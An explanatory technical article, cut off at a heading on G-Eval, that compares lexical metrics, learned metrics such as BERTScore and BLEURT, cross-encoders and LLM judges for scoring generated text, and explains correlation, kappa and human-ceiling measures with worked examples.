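# Learned reference-based metrics and LLM judges for scoring open-ended text: agreement with people, and cost

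## What is being scored, and how agreement with people is measured

Automatic evaluation of generated text uses a program, instead of a person, to score what a language model writes, such as summaries, translations, answers to questions or chat replies. People's ratings remain the standard, but they are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use programs for most comparisons, and researchers check the programs' scores against those ratings. Learned metrics and LLM judges now do most of this scoring. A learned metric is usually a small neural network that compares the text with an answer known to be good. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade the text. Judges cost more to run, and whether they agree with people well enough to justify the cost depends a good deal on how agreement is defined.

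Open-ended text is hard to score because many different answers can be good, so a program can't just check whether two strings are identical, as it can for a multiple-choice question. Suppose the question is why a ferry stopped running, and the reference (a text that counts as a good answer, usually written by a person) is "The harbour froze." The candidate (the generated text to be scored) might be "Ice closed the port," which is right even though the only word it shares with the reference is "the". Another candidate, "The harbour never froze," contains every word of the reference and is wrong. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) points out that many tasks need several references because good answers vary, and that scores become unreliable when the references are few or poor. Quality also depends on several things. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*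 (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a good news summary as one that captures the key information, stays faithful to the article and reads well. A candidate can do one of these and fail at another.

### Three families of scorer

A lexical metric counts the words or characters that the candidate and reference share. BLEU (2002) does this for translation and ROUGE (2004) for summaries, while chrF compares short runs of characters. These metrics need no neural network and cost almost nothing to run. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, consider them most useful when the output is short or must follow the reference closely. In the ferry example, they would rank the wrong answer above the right one.

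A learned metric replaces the counting with a neural network, so that a paraphrase can score well. Some learned metrics, such as BERTScore, are embedding metrics, which compare vectors from a network pretrained without human ratings. Others, such as BLEURT and COMET, are trained metrics, which researchers fit to human ratings or to labels of correctness. Embedding vectors are known to handle negation poorly. Oliva and colleagues note that two sentences with opposite meanings can have vectors that are close together.

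An LLM judge is a generative model that follows plain-language instructions to grade a candidate text or choose between two. Gao and colleagues found prompts that ask for a rating on a scale, the better of two texts, a ranking of several, a yes-or-no answer, or a list of errors. Users can change the criterion by rewriting a sentence of the prompt, which a metric does not allow. However, LLM judges are slow and expensive, and a small change in the prompt's wording can change the scores.

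Whether a scorer uses a reference doesn't depend on whether it is an LLM. COMET-QE, which Ito and colleagues describe, is a trained metric that predicts the human rating of a translation from only the source text and the translation. An LLM judge's prompt may or may not include a reference.

| | Uses a reference | Works without one |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical metric | BLEU, ROUGE, chrF | – |
| Learned metric | BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET | COMET-QE, CometKiwi |
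| LLM judge | reference-guided judge | reference-free judge, such as GEMBA-MQM for translation |

If BERTScore with a reference beats a judge without one, the reference may explain the difference, so the result is weak evidence about whether small networks are better scorers than large ones.

### Measures for scores

Take $n$ candidates, each with a human score $h_i$ and a score $m_i$ from the program. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points $(h_i, m_i)$ lie to a straight line:

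$$r=\frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

Pearson's $r$ runs from −1 to 1. Equal scores need no special rule, but $r$ is undefined if all the scores on one side are equal, because the denominator is then zero. One extreme point can dominate $r$. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, give an invented example in which adding one item, far above the rest on both scales, brings $r$ to 0.99 while Kendall's coefficient is 0.82. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found the same problem in real translation data, where outliers often led to false confidence in a metric.

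Spearman's correlation is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks, $\rho = r(\mathrm{rank}(h), \mathrm{rank}(m))$. A scorer that ranks items in the same order as people therefore gets $\rho = 1$, even if its scores are not linearly related to theirs. Tied items each get the average of the ranks they would have filled. The common shortcut $1-6\sum d_i^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks, is exact only when there are no ties.

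Kendall's correlation works on pairs of candidates. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that people and the scorer put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Let $T_h$ be the pairs with a tie only in the human scores, $T_m$ those with a tie only in the scorer's, and $T_{hm}$ those with a tie in both. The usual version is

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

A tie on one side enlarges the denominator and pulls $\tau_b$ towards zero. A tie on both sides drops out, so a scorer gets no credit for giving equal scores to equally good texts. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) notes that rank measures also penalise a scorer heavily for swapping two systems that are almost equal. For that reason, the yearly metrics competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) switched to Pearson for whole systems in 2014.

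Pairwise accuracy is easier to read, being just the share of pairs in the right order. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, used it for whole translation systems, on 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 systems. For each pair of systems one takes the difference in average score, $\Delta$, and checks its sign:

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac{\text{number of system pairs with } \mathrm{sign}(\Delta m)=\mathrm{sign}(\Delta h)}{\text{number of system pairs}}$$

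Averages over many texts hardly ever tie. Scores of single texts tie all the time, and for these Deutsch and colleagues proposed a version that counts a correctly predicted tie as a success:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{eq}=\frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$$

Their example has six items with human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. Scorer X gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Scorer Y gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which invents differences among four equal items and so gets six pairs wrong. Working out Pearson and Spearman for the same numbers fills in the picture:

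| Measure | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson $r$ | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Spearman $\rho$ | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Kendall $\tau_b$ | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| $\mathrm{acc}_{eq}$ | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The choice of agreement measure can decide which scorer ranks highest, because scorers produce ties at different rates. In the English–German data of WMT 2022, human raters gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs of translations of the same source text. COMET-22, a trained metric, tied on 1.3% of pairs, and a GPT-4 judge tied on 69.6%. An accuracy measure that rewards ties could therefore favour judges merely because their scales are coarse. Deutsch and colleagues correct for this with tie calibration, which treats two scores as equal when they differ by less than some threshold and picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

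Deutsch and colleagues also found a loophole in the older, common practice of computing $\tau_b$ separately for each source text and averaging the results. If a scorer gives every candidate for a text the same score, $\tau_b$ is undefined and the text is left out of the average. When they rounded a strong metric's scores into a few buckets, its average correlation rose by a large margin because difficult texts were left out.

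### Measures for verdicts

Many judges return a verdict instead of a number: "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", or else "correct" or "incorrect". Percentage agreement is the obvious measure and it misleads when one label is common. If people call 90% of answers correct, a scorer that answers "correct" every time agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

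$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_k p_k\,q_k$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of items that people and the scorer, respectively, label $k$. For the scorer that always outputs "correct", $p_e$ is 0.9 and kappa is zero.

Kappa treats a tie as one more label, so it matters whose ties a study kept. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chat answers with expert preferences. Percentage agreement was between 79% and 85%, and kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that cannot explain all of it. With three equally common labels, $p_e$ is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties probably account for much of the difference, because their percentage leaves out the items that people called a tie, while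 kappa apparently includes them.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) instead removed human ties from the data. Five judges re-judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous replies. The judges could still answer "tie", and did so on 12% to 22% of comparisons. Each of these ties counted as a disagreement, which lowers kappa somewhat. A judge that tied on 12% of comparisons and matched the voter on all the others would get a kappa of about 0.79. The study's median was 0.22, so the judges and voters also often picked different replies.

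Plain kappa is too strict for graded labels because it treats a near miss as a complete miss. Weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by its size, commonly the square of the distance between the two labels. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an LLM judge scored examples on a five-level scale. It matched the experts' score exactly for 66.7% of examples and was within one level for 98.5%, and the weighted kappa was 0.84.

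A high correlation does not imply high agreement. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than people do correlates with them perfectly but never agrees with them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, recommends interpreting the two separately. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges for both. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80, and only 27 of those also passed a comparison of their kappa with the kappa between human raters. Correlation may be enough for ranking systems, but applying a pass mark requires the scores themselves to be right.

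### Whole systems and single responses

Suppose two systems, A and B, each answer four prompts.

| Prompt | People prefer | Scorer gives the higher score to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | A | A |
| 3 | A | B |
| 4 | B | A |

People prefer A on three of the four prompts, and so does the scorer. System-level agreement, which measures whether average scores rank whole systems in the same order as people do, is therefore perfect. Response-level agreement measures whether the scores of single candidates match people's ratings, and here they match on two of the four prompts. Kappa is −0.33 because this 50% agreement is below the 62.5% expected by chance when two raters each choose A three times in four.

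*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines system-level and single-response agreement for $N$ systems and $M$ inputs. System-level correlation averages each system's scores over the inputs and correlates the $N$ averages with the human ones. For single responses there are three options: pool all $N\times M$ scores, correlate within each input and average, or correlate within each system and average. The last option measures whether a scorer can tell one system's better texts from its worse ones, and its result can differ greatly from the system-level figure. Averaged over 30 datasets, a GPT-4 judge using a 1–5 scale had a system-level correlation of 0.92 and a within-system correlation of 0.31. COMET had 0.73 and −0.01, and BERTScore 0.60 and −0.02. COMET's scores thus ranked the systems fairly well but, on average, did not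 show which of a given system's texts people liked. Twenty of the 30 datasets consist of stories or dialogue, where one reference is a weak guide to other good answers, so these averages probably favor the judge over the reference-based metrics.

Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but not errors that all point the same way. In the study by Han and Kim, the judge Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 with the voters, but its ranking of nine systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.89 with theirs. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a ranking correlation of 0.17. Voters had a clear preference in 23 pairs of systems, and in 16 of these Luna's verdicts did not settle on the voters' choice at any sample size tried, up to 100 verdicts a pair. A ranking of nine systems is coarse, since the difference between a correlation of 0.89 and one of 0.67 is only four pairs of systems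 out of 36.

A developer choosing between two models needs system-level agreement. Someone picking the best of several drafts, or rewarding a model for good answers during training, needs response-level agreement, which high system-level agreement doesn't guarantee. System-level figures are also not very reliable for choosing among scorers. Gao and colleagues randomly split their datasets in half and ranked 32 scorers on each half. The two rankings correlated at 0.49 when based on system-level Kendall correlation and at 0.77 when based on Pearson correlation over the pooled responses.

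### The human ceiling

Any figure for a scorer's agreement with people should be reported with the human ceiling, which is how well one human rater agrees with another on the same items. A scorer's correlation of 0.5 with human ratings is poor if two people correlate at 0.9, but excellent if they correlate at 0.5.

*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) compares human annotators with translation metrics by treating one set of expert annotations as the truth and ranking the other annotators alongside the metrics. On English–German data from 2020, two other sets of expert annotations, made with the same error-marking method, put 59% and 57% of translation pairs in the same order as the first set, counting ties as $\mathrm{acc}_{eq}$ does. BLEURT-20 reached 52%. On the 2023 data, three expert sets reached 58%, 58% and 47%, the LLM judge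 GEMBA-MQM reached 59%, and MetricX-23-QE, a trained metric that works without a reference, reached 63%.

Scorers can evidently exceed this ceiling, but Proietti and colleagues decline to conclude that metrics now evaluate better than experts. A metric may have learned the habits of the particular raters whose scores are treated as correct. Moreover, $\mathrm{acc}_{eq}$ seems to favour scorers with continuous scales, and the 2023 comparison uses only 145 source texts. These seem to be good reasons for caution, and they apply to any claim that a scorer has reached human level.

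Noise in the human labels can also make a scorer look better than it is. When two people disagree about an item, even a coin flip between their two labels will match one of them, which is more agreement than they had with each other. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore grouped items by how much people agreed. One task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, with five human labels per item. Over all items, Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that allows any number of raters) was 0.70 among people and 0.72 between an LLM and the human majority, so the LLM seemed to agree with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, alpha was 1.00 among people but 0.83 between the LLM and the majority. The same pattern appeared in summary ratings and chat preferences.

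The comparison is slightly biased against the machine because the items were selected for agreement among five people, which fixes the human figure at 1.00. A sixth person would presumably score below that too. Still, errors on items that nobody finds doubtful are worth knowing about, and the overall figure doesn't show them.

The ceiling also has to be like for like. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a judge's correlation with the mean of 16 expert raters to the correlation between pairs of single experts, and the judge comes out well ahead. But the mean of 16 raters is much less noisy than one rater, so anybody would correlate better with it. If single raters correlate with each other at $\rho_1$ and their errors are independent, one more rater of the same quality correlates with the mean of $k$ others at

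$$\rho_1\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}}$$

With $\rho_1=0.4$ and $k=16$, this is 0.60. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 would look far better than the experts, even though it is only as good as one of them. The right comparison is the correlation between one expert and the mean of the rest.

### Preference and correctness

All these measures need human labels or a substitute for them. Preference labels record which answer people like better, while correctness labels record whether an answer is right and often come from an answer key or a test program instead of a rater.

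Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that crowd preferences are a poor guide on hard questions, because people short of time and expertise favour answers that are longer or sound plausible. They say that judges should first consider whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and should compare style only between answers that pass on both. Their benchmark has 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. In each pair, one answer had passed an automatic check and the other had failed it. GPT-4o wrote both, so style gives little indication of which is correct. Many strong models of 2024 were barely better than guessing at picking the correct answer.

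Judges have improved a great deal since then, much more visibly on correctness labels than on preferences. In Norman and colleagues' tests of 21 judges, kappa on JudgeBench's correctness labels ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. On MT-Bench's preference labels, the same judges all fell between 0.38 and 0.51. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The human ceiling is again a plausible explanation, since a more capable judge has little room to score higher where labels depend partly on taste. Han and Kim found that two small, cheap judges were closer to Chatbot Arena voters than the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but they warn that being closer to voters does not make a verdict more correct.

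*JudgeProfile* (2026) sorts 17 datasets into preference-labelled and benchmark-labelled groups, but cautions that preference labels may also depend on correctness. People tend to prefer the right answer when they can recognise it, so a scorer's agreement with preferences on easy questions may be a poor guide to its agreement on hard ones.

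## Short answers: how embedding metrics and cross-encoders compare a text with a reference

Short factual answers are probably the easiest open-ended text to score, because the reference usually contains everything a good answer needs, but lexical metrics, which count shared words, still often misjudge them. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about how many plant species the Amazon region has, where the reference is "40,000" and the candidate is "tens of thousands". The two answers share no words, so a lexical metric gives a score of 0, but people judged them partly similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1).

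To find which kind of scorer best predicts such judgements, the study compared word overlap and BERTScore with a bi-encoder, which turns each answer into a vector separately, and a cross-encoder, which processes both answers together. It included no LLM judge, but learned metrics still use the techniques it compared.

Risch and colleagues used three sets of answer pairs. The first two sets pair answers that different people gave to the same question. One has 942 pairs from SQuAD, an English set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and the other has 425 from its German counterpart, GermanQuAD. Two of the researchers labelled each pair 0 for different meanings ("power steering" and "air conditioning"), 1 if one answer was a less detailed version of the other ("Joseph Priestley" and "Priestley"), or 2 for the same meaning ("UV" and "ultraviolet"). A third settled disagreements. The last set,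 NQ-open, has 3,658 pairs of a reference and a model's answer to a question that somebody typed into Google. Its labels came from an earlier project and record whether the model's answer was definitely incorrect, possibly correct or definitely correct.

### BERTScore step by step

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaced exact word matching with a comparison of vectors. The vectors come from BERT, a network trained to predict missing words in large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one vector for each. The vector depends on the whole sentence, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan".

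Let $x_i$ be the vectors of the reference's tokens and $\hat x_j$ those of the candidate's, all scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity of two tokens is then just the product $s_{ij}=x_i^\top \hat x_j$, and computing it for every pair gives a matrix. Each token is matched with the most similar token on the other side, and several tokens may share the same match. Recall averages the best matches of the reference's tokens, precision averages those of the candidate's tokens, and F1 combines the two:

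$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j s_{ij},\qquad P=\frac{1}{|\hat x|}\sum_j \max_i s_{ij},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Take the ferry example again, with the reference "The harbour froze", the correct candidate "Ice closed the port" and invented similarities:

| | ice | closed | the | port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| harbour | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| froze | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

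The highest values in the rows are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, so recall is 0.83. The highest values in the columns are 0.7, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, so precision is 0.75, and F1 is 0.79.

Now take the wrong candidate, "The harbour never froze":

| | the | harbour | never | froze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| harbour | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| froze | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The wrong answer has a recall of 0.93, a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.86, so it scores higher than the right one. The word "never" supplies one of the four terms in precision and none in recall. Apart from that one term, it can lower the score only by changing the vectors of the words around it. In a twenty-word answer, it would supply only one of the twenty terms in precision.

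Users of BERTScore can give rare words more weight, which Zhang and colleagues found helped with image captions but not reliably with translation. When there are several references, BERTScore compares the text with each one and keeps the highest score.

### Separate vectors or a joint reading

A bi-encoder also compares vectors, but it uses one per text instead of one per token. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) averages BERT's token vectors and trains the network so that the cosine between two averages reflects how similar the sentences are. On the STS benchmark, a standard test of sentence similarity, plain BERT averages had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with human ratings. The trained version reached 0.77 without training on any of the benchmark's ratings.

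A cross-encoder joins the two texts with a separator and runs the network once on the result. In each layer, the attention mechanism lets every token's vector draw on every other token in both texts, and a final layer outputs a single score. The network can therefore compare "never" in the candidate directly with "froze" in the reference, or "1912" in one text with "1921" in the other. A bi-encoder encodes each text separately before the comparison, without information about which details will matter, and a single word may change a text's vector very little.

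This argument rests on how the networks are built, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Reimers and Gurevych trained cross-encoders and bi-encoders to rate how similar two arguments about gun control, gay marriage or the death penalty were. When the test covered the same topics as the training, the larger versions scored almost the same, at about 0.76. On a topic left out of training, the cross-encoder scored 0.60 and the bi-encoder 0.53. They attribute the gap to the fact that the cross-encoder can compare the sentences word by word.

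A model that reads both texts together can still fail if its training data contain no hard cases. Zhang and colleagues cite results on pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". The measure is the probability that a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A BERT classifier trained on ordinary question pairs got 0.35, presumably because it had learned to treat shared words as a sign of paraphrase. Adding swapped pairs to its training data raised this to 0.83. BERTScore, with no training on paraphrases, got 0.69.

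A cross-encoder reads two texts together, so it can't store a reusable vector for each one. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, it needs 49,995,000 passes through the network, which Reimers and Gurevych put at about 65 hours on one graphics processor. A bi-encoder needs 10,000 passes, which take about five seconds, and then compares the stored vectors almost instantly.

Those figures are for a search over all pairs, but scoring compares each candidate only with its own reference. If 20 systems answer the same 1,000 questions, the bi-encoder needs 20,000 passes for the candidates and 1,000 for the references, whose embeddings it can reuse for every system. The cross-encoder needs 20,000 passes, each over a longer input, so the gap is far smaller than in search.

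Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, timed the scorers from the 2021 study on a computer with four processor cores and no graphics card. For about 3,600 pairs, lexical metrics took around 10 seconds, the bi-encoder 2 minutes, BERTScore 3 minutes and the cross-encoder 10 minutes. Much of the fivefold gap between the bi-encoder and the cross-encoder probably comes from model size. The cross-encoder had twice as many layers, each about 1.8 times as large, so it needed roughly 3.6 times the arithmetic per token.

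### What the 2021 study found

Both encoders in the study were trained on the STS benchmark, in which people rated the similarity of sentences from captions, news and forums. Risch and colleagues ran BERTScore twice, once with an ordinary pretrained network and once with the bi-encoder's network. They also separated the pairs that shared no words from those that shared some. Each cell gives the correlation with the human labels, first as Pearson's $r$, then as Kendall's $\tau_b$.

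| Answer pairs | ROUGE-L | BERTScore, pretrained only | BERTScore, similarity-trained | Bi-encoder | Cross-encoder | One annotator against another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no shared words | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.15 | 0.52 / 0.32 | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.56 / 0.29 | 0.61 / 0.48 |
| SQuAD, some shared words | 0.56 / 0.46 | 0.61 / 0.48 | 0.70 / 0.57 | 0.69 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
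| GermanQuAD, no shared words | 0.16 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.01 | 0.41 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.27 | 0.49 / 0.33 | 0.64 / 0.57 |
| GermanQuAD, some shared words | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.52 / 0.41 | 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.56 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.54 |
| NQ-open, no shared words | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.13 | – |
| NQ-open, some shared words | 0.40 / 0.33 | 0.16 / 0.11 | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.54 / 0.42 | – |

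The cross-encoder had the highest Pearson correlation on every group of pairs, but it lost its lead on English pairs with no shared words when measured by Kendall's correlation. These pairs make up 85% of NQ-open and are the ones that most need something better than word overlap. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus cleaned the data and found the same result with Spearman's correlation. They also found that the cross-encoder's scores cluster near zero, so the few high scores may dominate Pearson's $r$, which would explain the different results.

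The comparison is an imperfect test of architecture because the cross-encoder was the larger network and handled one language, while the bi-encoder handled two. The pretrained version of BERTScore also used a 12-layer BERT, although Zhang and colleagues recommend a 24-layer network for English. The table does clearly show that training on similarity ratings helps. Replacing BERTScore's pretrained network with one trained on these ratings raised $r$ from 0.27 to 0.52 on the SQuAD pairs with no shared words, a much bigger gain than the further one from switching to the cross-encoder.

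The last column compares one annotator with another, while the scorers are compared with the majority label, so it isn't a fair human ceiling for them either. The cross-encoder's 0.75 against the annotators' 0.68 is therefore weak evidence that it outperforms a person.

The study's English cross-encoder, stsb-roberta-large, is still in use. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) tests it, among other models, on questionnaire items.

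### BLEURT: fitting a cross-encoder to ratings of generated text

A cross-encoder can also learn from ratings of generated text, so that it predicts quality instead of general similarity. Such ratings are scarce. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) had 5,360 rated translations to train on for their test on the 2017 WMT data, and a network fitted to so few examples may fail on text that differs from them. To address this, they added a stage of training on synthetic pairs.

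They started from BERT and took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia. They damaged or rephrased each passage by blanking out words and letting BERT fill the gaps, by translating it into another language and back, or by deleting words. This produced about 6.5 million pairs of original and altered texts without human labour. For each pair, the network learned to predict several automatic signals at once: the BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values, how likely a translation system was to turn one text into the other, and a separate classifier's prediction of whether one text entails or contradicts the other. The contradiction signal encourages the network to treat an added "never" as a change in meaning, rather than just one extra word.

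They then fitted the network to human ratings. BLEURT takes the vector $v$ that BERT computes for the pair as a whole and predicts the rating as $\hat y = Wv+b$. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and all of BERT's weights to reduce the squared error $(y-\hat y)^2$.

On the 2017 data, the average Kendall correlation with human ratings of single translations was 0.32 for BLEU, 0.58 for the best version of BERTScore, 0.60 for BLEURT without the synthetic stage and 0.63 with it. The synthetic stage mattered much more when the test data differed from the training data. Sellam and colleagues trained on poor translations and tested on good ones, because a metric may have to score better systems than those it was trained on. As the mismatch grew, BLEURT without synthetic pairs fell below BERTScore and then below BLEU, but with them it still performed well in all but the most extreme case. When they removed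 the signals one at a time, they found that BERTScore and entailment helped, while BLEU and ROUGE slightly hurt.

Any trained metric has this weakness, because systems keep improving after people have rated the training data. This includes the translation metrics COMET and MetricX, which also fit a pretrained network to human ratings.

### Where similarity misleads

All of these scorers measure an answer's closeness to a reference, or learn to predict a rating from it, but a wrong answer can be very close to the reference. If the reference is "1912", then "1913" is about as similar as a different answer can be. A correct answer can also be very different from the reference. One NQ-open question asks for a city in the American Midwest, and the reference is Des Moines. The model answered Kansas City, which is also correct, but no measure of similarity between the two names can show that.

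Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus note that the NQ-open labels record correctness, while the other two sets record similarity. This may be one reason every neural scorer did worse on NQ-open. They also cite Bulian and colleagues (2022), who trained a BERT matcher to decide whether two answers are equivalent and found that it did better when its input included the question. Some later encoders go further and are trained on verdicts of correctness.

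Many of the cross-encoder's errors came from missing knowledge. It gave very low scores to some answers that people had accepted, and the largest group of these involved names, different descriptions of the same thing, and synonyms. Scoring "Walter Padick" correctly against "Randall Flagg", for example, requires knowing that both are names for the same character in *The Dark Tower*. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus built a training set of about 40,000 pairs of names and retrained the bi-encoder on it, but the bi-encoder's Spearman correlation on NQ-open pairs with no shared words rose only from 0.21 to 0.25.

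The cross-encoder also handled numbers poorly. It gave "11" and "eleven" a score of 0.09, but 0.89 when the order was reversed. A cross-encoder's output can depend on the order of its inputs, unlike the cosine of two separate vectors. Averaging the scores from both orders would remove the asymmetry but double the computation, and the average here, 0.49, would still be too low for two identical numbers. When Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus dropped the questions with a number in the reference, the cross-encoder agreed with people slightly less than before, so numbers don't explain the weak results on NQ-open.

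A single reference is less useful when good answers can vary more. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scored code that models had translated from one programming language into another, where two correct programs can look quite different. BERTScore, using a network trained on code, had a Pearson correlation of 0.32 with human scores, about the same as the lexical metric chrF++ at 0.34. A GPT-4o judge with no reference reached 0.79. On summaries of code, the judge reached only 0.23, compared with 0.22 for BERTScore and 0.47 for ROUGE-L. Embedding metrics' scores also closely tracked those of lexical metrics on two of the paper's three tasks, so comparing vectors seems to add little to comparing words, at least on code.

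The numbers themselves can also mislead. BERTScore could in principle run from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that real scores fall in a much narrower band. They proposed a correction that uses a baseline $b$, the average score of a million pairs of unrelated sentences:

$$\hat F=\frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

If $b$ were 0.83, raw scores of 0.85 and 0.91 would become 0.12 and 0.47. The correction makes scores easier to read but doesn't change their order or their correlation with human ratings. A user who wants to label answers right or wrong still has to choose a threshold, and the best one may differ between tasks.

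BERTScore's narrow range of scores is a particular problem when it appears beside other measures. In *What Comes Next?*, Hyeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 32 systems that continue children's stories. Pipelines built on large models were well ahead according to LLM judges, but only slightly ahead on BERTScore. Hyeon and colleagues think the judges favoured long-winded text, since these pipelines wrote over 200 characters and the reference averaged 107. That is plausible, but a narrow range would produce the same pattern, so a small gap in BERTScore doesn't show that two systems are nearly equal. The narrow range also gives BERTScore little influence on an overall average such as the one they report.

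### Adding wrong answers to the comparison

In *A-VERT*, Aguirre, Caso and colleagues (2025) deal with both the threshold and the near miss by comparing the candidate with wrong answers as well as right ones. For example, if the reference is "1912" and the candidate is "It happened in 1913", a similarity of 0.90 to the reference might look like a pass. But if the candidate's similarity to a listed wrong answer, "1913", is 0.97, it is classed as wrong without anyone having to decide whether 0.90 is high enough.

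In general, let $g$ be the model's answer, let $c_i^{(n)}$ be the texts in group $n$ (correct or wrong), and let $r$ be any similarity scorer. A-VERT takes the best match in each group and picks the group with the higher value:

$$S^{(n)}=\max_i r(c_i^{(n)},g),\qquad n^*=\arg\max_n S^{(n)}$$

Because models tend to answer in full sentences, Aguirre and colleagues also add versions of each target such as "Therefore, the answer is: 1912".

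They tested this on three language models' answers to two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and to bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions without listed options. People labelled 16,380 answers as correct or wrong. The scorers were bi-encoders, sold as embedding models, and cross-encoders, which search engines use as "rerankers" to order results. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy at its best setting. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on correct answers and on wrong ones, so guessing would give 0.5.

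| Model family and size | Bi-encoder | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.847 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.836 | 0.955 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.842 | 0.942 |
| GTE ModernBERT, 0.15 billion | 0.742 | 0.927 |

This is a fairer test of the two designs than the 2021 study because the sizes match, although the training still differs. The cross-encoder scores at least ten points higher each time, and the smallest one outscores a bi-encoder more than fifty times its size. But the design doesn't guarantee a good result, since two other cross-encoders, from BGE and Jina, reached only 0.83 and 0.82, below the best bi-encoder.

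The main limitation is that the method needs a list of wrong answers. Multiple-choice tests include one, and for bAbI, Aguirre and colleagues extracted the possible answers from the program that generates the questions. Most open questions have no such list, and a candidate that is wrong in an unlisted way is still assigned to whichever group is closer. On the multiple-choice questions, the model had also seen the options before answering, so much of the scorer's job was to identify which option the model had picked, which is easier than judging a free answer. Aguirre and colleagues say that the method does not directly apply to summaries, translations or code.

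## Summaries: the G-Eval experiment and how a prompted judge produces a score

An LLM judge can score a summary by checking it against the article, without a reference or a list of wrong answers. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) was one of the best-known early tests of this idea, first posted in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The models it used are now several generations old, but its procedure still shows how a prompted judge produces a score.

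### From a prompt to a score

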